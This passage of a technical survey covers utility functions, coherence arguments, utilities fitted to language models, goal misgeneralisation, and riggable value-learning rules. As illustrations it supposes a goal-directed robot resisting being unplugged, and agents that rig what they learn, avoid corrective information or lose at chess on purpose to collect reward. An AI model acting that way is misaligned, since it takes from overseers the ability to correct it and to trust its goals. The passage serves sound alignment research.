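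$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)],$$

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The first step may shrink the difference or remove it, but can't reverse it. In Rosa's weekend, coffee is the better Sunday drink after tea on Saturday, and tea is the better one after coffee. No ranking of the two Sunday drinks survives both beginnings.

No utility function at all can represent a goal that breaks one of the first four axioms. Goals with limits on averages are a practical example. Suppose the designers want the robot to serve as many drinks as it can while causing at most half a spill per morning on average. Working slowly serves one drink with no spills, and working fast serves two drinks with one spill. Fast breaks the limit, so slow is better. A half-and-half mixture of fast and slow serves 1.5 drinks with half a spill on average, which is allowed. Mixing slow with itself still serves only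 one drink, so the mixture containing fast is now better. Independence forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals, known as constrained Markov decision processes, can also break continuity.

A strict priority for safety also breaks continuity. Suppose the robot must never accept any extra risk of scalding Rosa for the sake of a better drink. The right drink is better than the wrong one, and the wrong one is better than a scald. Continuity requires that some lottery between the right drink and a scald be exactly as good as the wrong drink, but this robot prefers the wrong drink to any lottery that includes a scald, however unlikely. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study how to represent such preferences with a list of rewards that the agent compares in order, using the second only to break ties in the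 first. They identify a simple condition under which designers need at least two rewards. The best policies under these ordered rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have under a single reward.

In one small kitchen, a single number may work as well as two. If there are finitely many policies and none of them randomises, a large enough penalty for scalding ranks them exactly as the strict priority does. A kitchen with smaller risks would need a new penalty, and no finite penalty works for every lottery.

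Even where a reward function exists, it may not be very useful. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the interest in rewards has had more to do with how they help computation than with what they can express. The history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues always exists under the four axioms, but in general the agent must remember its entire past to calculate it.

### Options the agent cannot rank

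Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced machines will satisfy the four axioms anyway. They say theorems show that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They conclude that advanced agents will avoid such strategies and so will maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Arguments about sure-loss bets constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

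Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If you are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

The standard argument against gaps is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent poorer. An agent that owns the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, which it doesn't think worse. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though it knew about both trades from the start. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the album after the first trade. Thornley argues that the rule protects against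 every money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms by arguing that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. A defender of completeness can object that the egg with the dollar is no longer on offer at the second trade, and that a rational agent should look only at what it can still get. That may be right about rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, which can remember what they turned down and act on it. But Thornley's rule shows only that an agent with gaps could avoid exploitation, not that training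 would produce such an agent.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) presents a theorem for a world in which every action has a fully predictable result and the agent's values concern the state at some final time. Because nothing in that world is uncertain, the theorem falls far short of proving that agents must average utilities over probabilities.

Dewey's value learner has no preferential gaps, because its formula gives every policy a number. Gaps appear when designers choose not to set an exchange rate between the candidates. Suppose the robot cares about Rosa's enjoyment and her health, and ranks one drink above another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. A latte scores 0.9 for enjoyment and 0.3 for health, and a herbal tea scores 0.4 and 0.8. The robot can't rank them, even if a biscuit raises the latte's enjoyment to 0.95. A mixture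 utility would have to give the latte and the tea equal scores, but then the latte with the biscuit would score higher than the tea. So no mixture utility matches this robot's preferences.

Whether designers should fix the exchange rate is as much an ethical question as an engineering one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as mass or length. The paper concludes that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function has ruled out values that resist comparison, and should at least know this. London and Mohseni mention Kantian views that go further, on which putting a price on a person is possible but wrong.

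### Beliefs without exact probabilities

An agent may also lack exact probabilities. Suppose the robot knows only that the probability that Rosa wants tea is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each plan by its worst expected utility over that range. Serving either drink is worth 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives Rosa the right drink half the time whatever she wants, so it is worth 0.5, and the robot strictly prefers it to serving either drink. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it values the toss at the average of the values it gives to serving tea and serving coffee.

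Wyeth and Hutter found a case in which such caution reduces to ordinary maximisation. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions partway through a history, so its probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance instead, which could be divided among the possible continuations in any way. They value a policy with the *Choquet integral*, which in this setting equals the policy's lowest expected utility across all such divisions.

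For example, suppose that after serving tea the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to Rosa drinking it, worth 1, and 0.3 to her leaving it, worth 0, with the remaining 0.2 unassigned. Her chance of drinking it could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, so the worst expected utility is 0.5. The engineer gets the same result by adding a third outcome, "no prediction", with an exact probability of 0.2 and the utility of the worst continuation, which is 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this works in general for their agent with non-negative utilities. The worst case applies separately to each history at the point where the predictions stop, so tossing a coin does not improve the worst case, and independence still holds. They add that treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

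### Values that nobody has listed

To compute a mixture utility, an engineer needs the whole pool of candidates before the agent starts. But people often discover considerations that nobody had listed. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each thinks the choice is between fighting and splitting the fruit. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can split the orange in a way that gives both what they want.

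London and Mohseni model this as *refinement*, in which the agent divides an option into finer options using a distinction it had not considered. They assume that the agent's current rating of the option equals the rating it expects to give that option after refinement, and that the agent thinks the finer options might differ in value. They prove that refining the agent's best option has a strictly positive expected benefit, provided that the act of refining does not itself lower the agent's utility.

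Thinking before acting can help because the best of several unequal numbers is higher than their average. Suppose the robot rates serving tea at 0.6. It suspects that there are two equally likely ways to do it, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, but has not yet worked out what they are. If it acts now, it gets 0.6 on average. If it thinks first, it can choose the better way and get 0.8, so thinking is worthwhile if it loses less than 0.2 in value by doing so. When the expected gains shrink with each round of thinking, the agent should continue until the next gain would be smaller than the loss from another round.

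Refinement can also help with options that the agent cannot rank. The robot might discover a kind of latte that is both more enjoyable and healthier than either the ordinary latte or the herbal tea, and then it needs no exchange rate between enjoyment and health. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty allows for such a discovery, but that condition is close to assuming the conclusion.

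Their theorem only partly restores a maximiser. They define an ideal agent that has already considered every distinction and has a single utility function. An engineer who knew this function could write it down as a fixed objective, but the robot would then have nothing left to refine. The ordinary agent has probabilities for how valuable the finer options will turn out to be, so its decision whether to keep thinking is a standard expected-utility calculation. But these probabilities don't specify what the distinctions are. The engineer can work out in advance that thinking is worth 0.2, but cannot score a history in which the robot serves tea in a particular way, because nobody yet knows which way is worth 0.8. Adding a candidate called "something we haven't thought of" to the pool doesn't help, since computing the mixture utility requires that candidate's score for every history.

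The theorem also depends on the two assumptions and on how the agent scores its later choice. If the robot can predict that reflection will lower its rating of tea, the first assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. The benefit of 0.2 appears only if the robot scores its later choice by its refined ratings, which the robot in the 0.42 calculation did not do.

London and Mohseni summarise rational choice as "refine, then maximize" and treat a utility function as a provisional hypothesis about one's values. On that view, a fixed objective describes the agent between two rounds of reflection.

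### Equal utility, different regret

Even an exact rewriting can change other quantities that engineers care about. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) considers agents whose reward depends on things they don't directly perceive, such as a donor who never sees the lives their donation saves. An engineer can replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. This preserves every policy's expected utility, but it can change the agent's *Bayesian regret*, the average shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

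On the tea-and-coffee morning, the value learner asks and then obeys, for a utility of 0.9. A reference agent that knew what Rosa wanted would serve it without asking and get 1, so the regret is 0.1. For the robot whose only objective is the mixture utility W, the reference agent knows in advance which word the microphone will pick up, but serving tea unasked is still worth only 0.6 under W, and serving coffee unasked only 0.4. The best this reference agent can do is ask and obey, for 0.9, so the robot's regret is zero. As Kosoy explains, the reference agent knows how the observable world behaves but has to pretend ignorance when it calculates the reward.

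The gap can be much larger. In Kosoy's example, the first state is worth ½. After that, one of two actions always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and always observes the same thing. If both possibilities are equally likely, the rewritten reward is ½ at every step, whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent and its reference both expect a total of 5, so the regret is zero. A reference agent that knew the right action would get 9.5, so the true regret is 4.5, and more experience won't reduce it.

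Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by proving that its regret stays small. For the rewritten problem, such a proof is no evidence that the agent learns what people value, because in Kosoy's example an agent that learns nothing has zero regret. Kosoy adds that the rewritten reward is usually more complicated than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need far more computation.

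Kosoy solves this by keeping the hidden reward but requiring that it depend only on facts that some experiment could reveal. For example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier, and it can find out by weighing them. Kosoy proves that for problems of this kind, if the agent can see the full state and the experiments take a limited time on average, a suitable policy's regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

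## Why fitting a utility function to behaviour proves little

A robot that jams its own arm before Rosa speaks counts as a utility maximiser if jamming the arm scores points in its utility function. An engineer can write such a function for any policy by giving points for whatever the policy does. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent has a goal.

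### A utility function for a loose wire

Take any policy π that selects a definite action after every history, and give each complete history the utility

$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ selects,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, because its actions always match. No policy can get more than 1, and a policy that might depart from π gets less on average, so π maximises expected utility. (If π randomises, the engineer gives 1 to every history whose actions all had some chance of being selected. Then π is still a best policy, though not the only one.)

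Suppose a loose wire in Rosa's robot makes its arm jerk left, then right, then left. With two possible movements at each of three steps, there are eight possible histories. The robot maximises a utility function that gives 1 to left-right-left and 0 to the other seven. The resulting ranking also satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The function is useless for prediction because the engineer has to copy it from the behaviour. If a screw falls out and the arm stops after the second jerk, she writes down a different function, which gives 1 to left-right-still. She couldn't have known beforehand which of the two to write. If the robot instead maximised the number of jerks its arm makes, she could predict that, unlike a robot with a loose wire, it would keep its battery charged and try to stop Rosa from unplugging it.

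### The dispute over goals

Thornley denies that any theorem shows advanced machines will be *coherent*, meaning they will maximise the expected value of some utility function. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had used the example of a twitching robot to argue against the argument's next step, from "a superintelligent machine will be coherent" to "it will pursue some goal in ways that endanger people".

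Shah objected that everything maximises some utility function, including a robot with a loose wire, which is no threat to humanity. So maximising expected utility doesn't by itself show that a machine is dangerous or *goal-directed*, which roughly means that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this as a point of logic.

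In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo sided with Shah after examining the natural objection that the theorems concern agents who care how the world turns out, whereas the loose wire's function scores the robot's movements. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It might simply like round trips if its utility can depend on the whole trajectory, but if its utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment, it seems to have paid $150 to end up where it started.

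Ngo objects that the second reading excludes perfectly sensible goals. An author might want to write a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years, and no single moment would show whether the author had succeeded. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state. It is older, perhaps sunburnt, and has new memories, and no theorem forbids it from caring about those things. (Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the main point.)

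This means that behaviour alone cannot prove an agent incoherent, but it is less of an obstacle in practice. An observer can assume in advance that the agent cares only about the city and the money, and then learn a good deal from watching it. But the observer is then testing that assumption, which does not come from the theorems.

Some defenders of the theorems reply that they were meant only to describe an agent that already has a goal and pursues it well. On this view, expected utility is the right mathematics for the agents that people worry about, whatever it implies about loose wires. Shah does not object to this version, since it assumes that the agent has a goal.

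Grace (2021) gives a more ambitious reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely than others. It also applies to an agent's internal preferences, which an observer can't infer from its actions. Grace imagines two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary now, but we should expect the second to drive off once its couple agree.

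Grace applies this to an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing with sales staff. But if it actually prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, then the program and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and a consistent rival would have an advantage over it. Grace expects the repaired program to resemble the old one but waste less, because few repairs would make it value some peculiar sequence of purchases.

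Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, Shah agreed that a machine with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to become a more consistent maximiser. But Shah doubted an earlier step in the argument, from "this machine is intelligent" to "this machine cares about something", and thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

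Ngo raised a harder problem in the same discussion. Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the machine, and nobody has defined those without referring to behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die when they take too much damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with the most health points would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a workable system of health points would still greatly help a doctor decide whom to treat first. Both can be right, since a rough summary may predict a system's behaviour well enough without describing how the system works.

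The missing premise, that the machine cares about outcomes, may come from how people build machines. Levine notes that an agent with circular preferences ends up poorer than it began, so competition may select against it. Levine also notes that reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with an explicit numerical objective. These reasons to expect goal-directed machines rest on facts about markets and training methods, not on the fact that a utility function can be fitted to behaviour.

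### When a utility description is informative

A utility function is the right tool for predicting some systems. Someone playing chess against a computer predicts its next move much better by asking what would win than by tracing its code. For the loose wire, "left, right, left" is already a complete prediction, and a program that simulated the kitchen and then applied the 0/1 function would be longer and no more accurate. We could therefore call a system goal-directed when the shortest accurate way to predict it uses a utility function. If we used the easiest way to predict it instead, the answer would depend partly on the observer. A person who knows nothing about computers may predict a laptop best by supposing that it wants things, but this doesn't show that the laptop is dangerous.

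Limiting what the function may depend on also makes a fit informative. Suppose the robot serves either tea or coffee on each of ten mornings, which makes 1,024 possible sequences. The 0/1 construction fits all of them. But if the function must score only the drink served, in the same way every morning and with no ties, then only "tea every time" and "coffee every time" are optimal. A robot that served drinks at random would match such a function in 2 cases out of 1,024, so if the robot serves tea all ten times, the fit is evidence that it isn't choosing at random.

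A utility function might fit the robot's behaviour only because its arm is stuck on the tea caddy. The engineer can check by moving the caddy to a high shelf. A robot that aims to serve tea will look for the caddy, while a stuck arm will close on empty air. Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat by wiring its output to an air conditioner. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder still, so it keeps a room warm only while the machinery around it stays the same.

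Even a robot that passes such tests may leave the engineer unsure what it values, because actions depend on beliefs too. Suppose she tells the robot each morning the probability α that Rosa wants tea, and finds that it switches from coffee to tea when α reaches 0.4. Suppose she also knows that it gets 1 for the right drink, properly made, and 0 for anything else. If it expects its tea to turn out well with probability *a* and its coffee with probability *b*, the switch happens where

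$$0.4\,a=0.6\,b,$$

so the robot acts as if its tea were 1.5 times as likely to turn out well. But if she doesn't know its utility function, she can explain the same switch by supposing that both drinks are equally reliable and that the robot values satisfying a wish for tea 1.5 times as much. As Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this switching trick. Suppose an engineer knows the agent's utility function, and the agent chooses almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its surroundings. The engineer can then infer from its choices an approximate causal model of everything in those surroundings that affects its utility. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter those surroundings, and it doesn't establish whether the agent itself contains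 such a model.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. It describes a non-agent, or *device*, directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes's rule to compare the two explanations. The paper illustrates the method with the paths of an object in a small grid world.

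In a simplified version, Rosa's kitchen is a four-by-four grid. The robot starts in one corner, moves three squares east and three north, and stops at the kettle in the opposite corner. The hypotheses "device" and "agent" each start with a probability of 0.5. A device follows a rule that assigns one of four moves to each square, and all such rules are equally likely. The robot left six different squares, so the device hypothesis gives its path a probability of (1/4)⁶, or 1/4,096.

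An agent heads for one of the sixteen squares by a shortest route and picks at random when two moves are equally good. The chance that its target is the kettle's square is 1/16. At each of the first three squares it could have gone east or north, so the chance that it would take this route to the kettle is 1/8. The path has a probability of 1/128 under the agent hypothesis, 32 times its probability under the device hypothesis, so the probability that the robot is an agent rises to 32/33, or about 0.97. If the robot had shuttled back and forth between two squares, that path would have had a probability of 1/16 under the device hypothesis. None of the sixteen targets would produce it, so the robot would be a device.

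The result depends on keeping the list of possible goals short. If the engineer replaces the sixteen targets with the 0/1 functions of all possible device rules, equally weighted, the agent hypothesis gives every path the same probability as the device hypothesis. The probability of "agent" then stays at 0.5 whatever the robot does.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score in place of a verdict. They ask how much better one predicts a system's choices by assuming that it favours options with high utility than by guessing that all options are equally likely. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score for a utility function U is

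$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad p_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta U(a)},$$

where the average is over what the system actually does, and β measures how reliably it picks the better option, as in the Boltzmann model of Rosa's mistakes. Suppose Rosa wants tea half the time and coffee half the time, always says which, and U is 1 for the right drink. A robot that always serves the right drink scores 1 bit per morning. One that is right nine times in ten scores about 0.53 bits, and one that always serves tea scores 0. Under its own 0/1 function, however, the robot that always serves tea also scores a full bit. The score means something only relative to a function, or a limited set of functions, that the researcher had a reason to choose.

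### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, which had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which state of the world they preferred. For most experiments they asked each question ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the options.

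They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. To predict how often the model picks *x* over *y*, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

The predicted probability is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

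This is a much stronger test than the 0/1 construction. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the fitted function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, so it could not fit most possible sets of choices. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the function on choices not used in the fitting, and its accuracy rose with the size of the model. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, and the largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of the prizes.

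Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues add that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that the models increasingly use them to make decisions.

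When the models had no clear favourite, some picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because the utility function fits much better after they average over both orders of the options. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a meaningless bias towards one letter. A forced choice also can't reveal the kind of preferential gap Thornley describes, because the model can't decline to choose.

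Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking the versions, they kept 100 sets of seven and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

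On average over 16 model configurations, win rates rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of ladders. This test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they identified the intended order 97.3% of the time. A curve that never falls fitted the win rates closely on average, and a simple statistical model predicted unseen choices well. The models' choices thus follow a general trend that a utility function can capture, but with many local reversals that a true maximiser of that function would not make.

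Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. Among three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Their results on size may differ from those of Mazeika and colleagues because the tests differ. A model can avoid cycles among 500 unrelated outcomes and still fail when one of them changes slightly.

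### Whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the fitting on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly.

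Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models did no better work when winning would save 1,000 lives than when the prompt offered nothing.

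The models could do better work when prompted to. Adding a plea for effort improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, and entries written with the plea won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also tested causes that most people would call harmful. After they removed outright refusals, entries written for these causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So a stated consequence can affect the work, at least when it is one developers have probably trained models to avoid.

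This experiment directly tested the fitted functions in an unseen situation, and they failed. It doesn't show that the models have no goals, since a model might not have believed the sponsor was real, or might have goals that none of the outcomes affected. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, and they measured only writing quality. They also cite Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

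A model's statements and its behaviour can differ in other ways. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison of the two because its "revealed" choices were hypothetical and nothing indicated to the models that the choices were real. It reports that Yamin and colleagues (2026), who did examine revealed preferences, found only moderate coherence. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state almost the same values but often behave in ways that don't match them.

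Similar trouble arises when a designer uses a language model to estimate what a person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that Rosa would pay $5 for a latte and $3 for a tea, it should also estimate that she would pay $2 to exchange the tea for the latte. The models' answers departed so far from this pattern that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. A robot that took its candidate utility functions from such answers would get different scores depending on how its designers phrased the question.

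### The design, the behaviour and the network

People who call a system a utility maximiser may be making any of three claims, none of which implies the next. The first is that the system's design is equivalent to maximising the mixture utility W. This is a theorem about an ideal agent, and it is informative because an engineer can compute W from the learning rule before the robot does anything. The second is that some function U fits what the system did. This is always true if U is unrestricted, and is an experimental result like those above if U is restricted. The third is that a trained network represents U internally and uses it to choose actions.

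Training can produce a network that doesn't match its design. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which Levine cites, Alex Turner argued against assuming that a network trained on a reward will try to obtain that reward. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to high scores. Those computations need not include any representation of the reward. Turner allows that a network might come to seek reward, but anyone who claims that a particular network does so has to show it.

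In a well-known example that Levine also cites, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so nobody could have told the two goals apart by fitting a utility function to the agent's training behaviour.

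The same thing can happen with W. Suppose engineers train a network on the tea-and-coffee morning, with W as its reward, but Rosa answers "tea" on every training morning. A network that asks her and serves what she asks for gets 0.9 each time, and so does one that asks and then serves tea regardless. On the first morning that she says "coffee", the first network gets 0.9 again and the second gets −0.1. The proof that W matches the value learner is still correct, but the second network maximises W only on mornings when Rosa says "tea".

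Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it contains. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict an outcome's fitted utility from the network's internal activity as it reads the description. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. The network therefore contains this information, but may do so for some other reason, such as tracking how pleasant most people would find the outcome. A stronger test would be to change that internal activity and check whether the model's choices change to match, across tasks as well as in forced choices. According to Levine, activation steering, the existing technique for making such changes, is often unreliable.

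In September 2026, Levine's list of advances that AI safety needs still included a theory that could predict a trained agent's effective utility function from its training. Without one, engineers have to test each network in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

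## Checking whether the agent can steer what it learns

A value learner may be able to choose what it learns, for example by picking whom to ask or by pressuring the person who answers. An engineer can check for this fault before training. Armstrong and colleagues noted that the mixture utility W doesn't reveal it.

Suppose a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. The mother always recommends banking, which will bring the child a reward of 10, and the father always recommends medicine, which will bring a reward of 1. W therefore gives 10 to asking the mother and 1 to asking the father. A second child has no interest in careers and a fixed reward function that gives 10 for talking to a mother and 1 for talking to a father. The first child can steer what it learns by choosing which parent to ask, but the second has nothing to learn. Since W is the same for both children, the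 engineer can't use it to tell them apart and has to check the learning rule itself.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable rules

If we average the candidate reward functions after a history h, without scoring anything yet, we get another reward function:

$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R.$$

For example, if the child gives banking a probability of 0.7 after h, then e(h) is 0.7 times the banker function plus 0.3 times the doctor function. W(h) is the score that e(h) gives to h itself. The test for steering also needs the scores that e(h) gives to other histories, which W leaves out.

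A learning rule is *unriggable* if the agent's choices never change the expected value of e(h). Formally, from any history so far, h_m, the average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy π. Otherwise the rule is *riggable*. An engineer can prove that a rule is riggable by finding two policies with different averages. Proving that it is unriggable means covering every policy from every history, which takes either a very small problem or a mathematical argument.

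A stronger property is *uninfluenceable*. Write μ for an environment, meaning a full specification of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. A rule is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which depend on the environment alone, such that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. An earlier online note, *uninfluenceable agents*, states the idea in terms of the world's initial state, which no later action can change.

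Whether a rule has these properties also depends on what the agent believes about its environment. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the career example, in which the child asks one parent, hears "banker" or "doctor", and becomes certain of whatever it hears. They keep this rule fixed and change only the child's starting beliefs about its parents.

If the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the rule is uninfluenceable. The right career is the one both parents would name, and the child can learn it by asking either of them.

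If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child expects an even mixture of the two reward functions whichever parent it asks, so the rule is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In one of the possible families, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from its mother, it is certain of banking and might still belong to this family, so an uninfluenceable rule would have to give banking a probability of 1 in this family. If the child instead hears "doctor" from its father, the same reasoning requires medicine to have a probability of 1 there. Banking and medicine can't both have a probability of 1 in the same family.

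If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", the rule is riggable, because the child can choose what it learns by choosing which parent to ask.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still exploit an unriggable rule. In another example from the same paper, an agent plays chess as White if a coin lands heads and as Black if it lands tails, and it earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The rule is unriggable because there is an even chance that the agent will be rewarded for a White win whether or not it swaps. The agent will swap anyway, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

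The average does not show this because the changes after heads and tails cancel out. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already described the problem and a stricter test. He gave the name "conservation of expected ethics" to the requirement that no action may change the expected probability of any candidate, and showed that this requirement fails when a statement mixes values with facts.

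His agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can produce three of whichever is easier to produce or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will produce three of the easier one, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder one is the right goal, it will produce one of those, which is worth 1. The agent therefore avoids the source, even though listening would leave each goal with an expected probability of 0.5.

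Armstrong's stricter condition applies the same requirement after the agent has been given any fact f:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[P(R\mid f,a)]=P(R\mid f)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

In the chess example, let f be "the coin lands heads". The probability that the agent wants White to win is then 1 without the swap and 0 with it, so the rule fails. The career rule with four equally likely families also fails if f is "your mother would say banker and your father would say doctor". Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

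### What the theorems guarantee

Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable. From the history h_m, the expected reward function under such a rule is

$$\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h_m)\sum_R P(R\mid\mu)\,R,$$

and the policy appears nowhere in it.

The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable rule has an uninfluenceable counterpart, perhaps over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same e(h) after every complete history. The two rules therefore have the same W and the same best policies. For the child with four equally likely families, the counterpart could be

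- 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D if both parents would say "banker",
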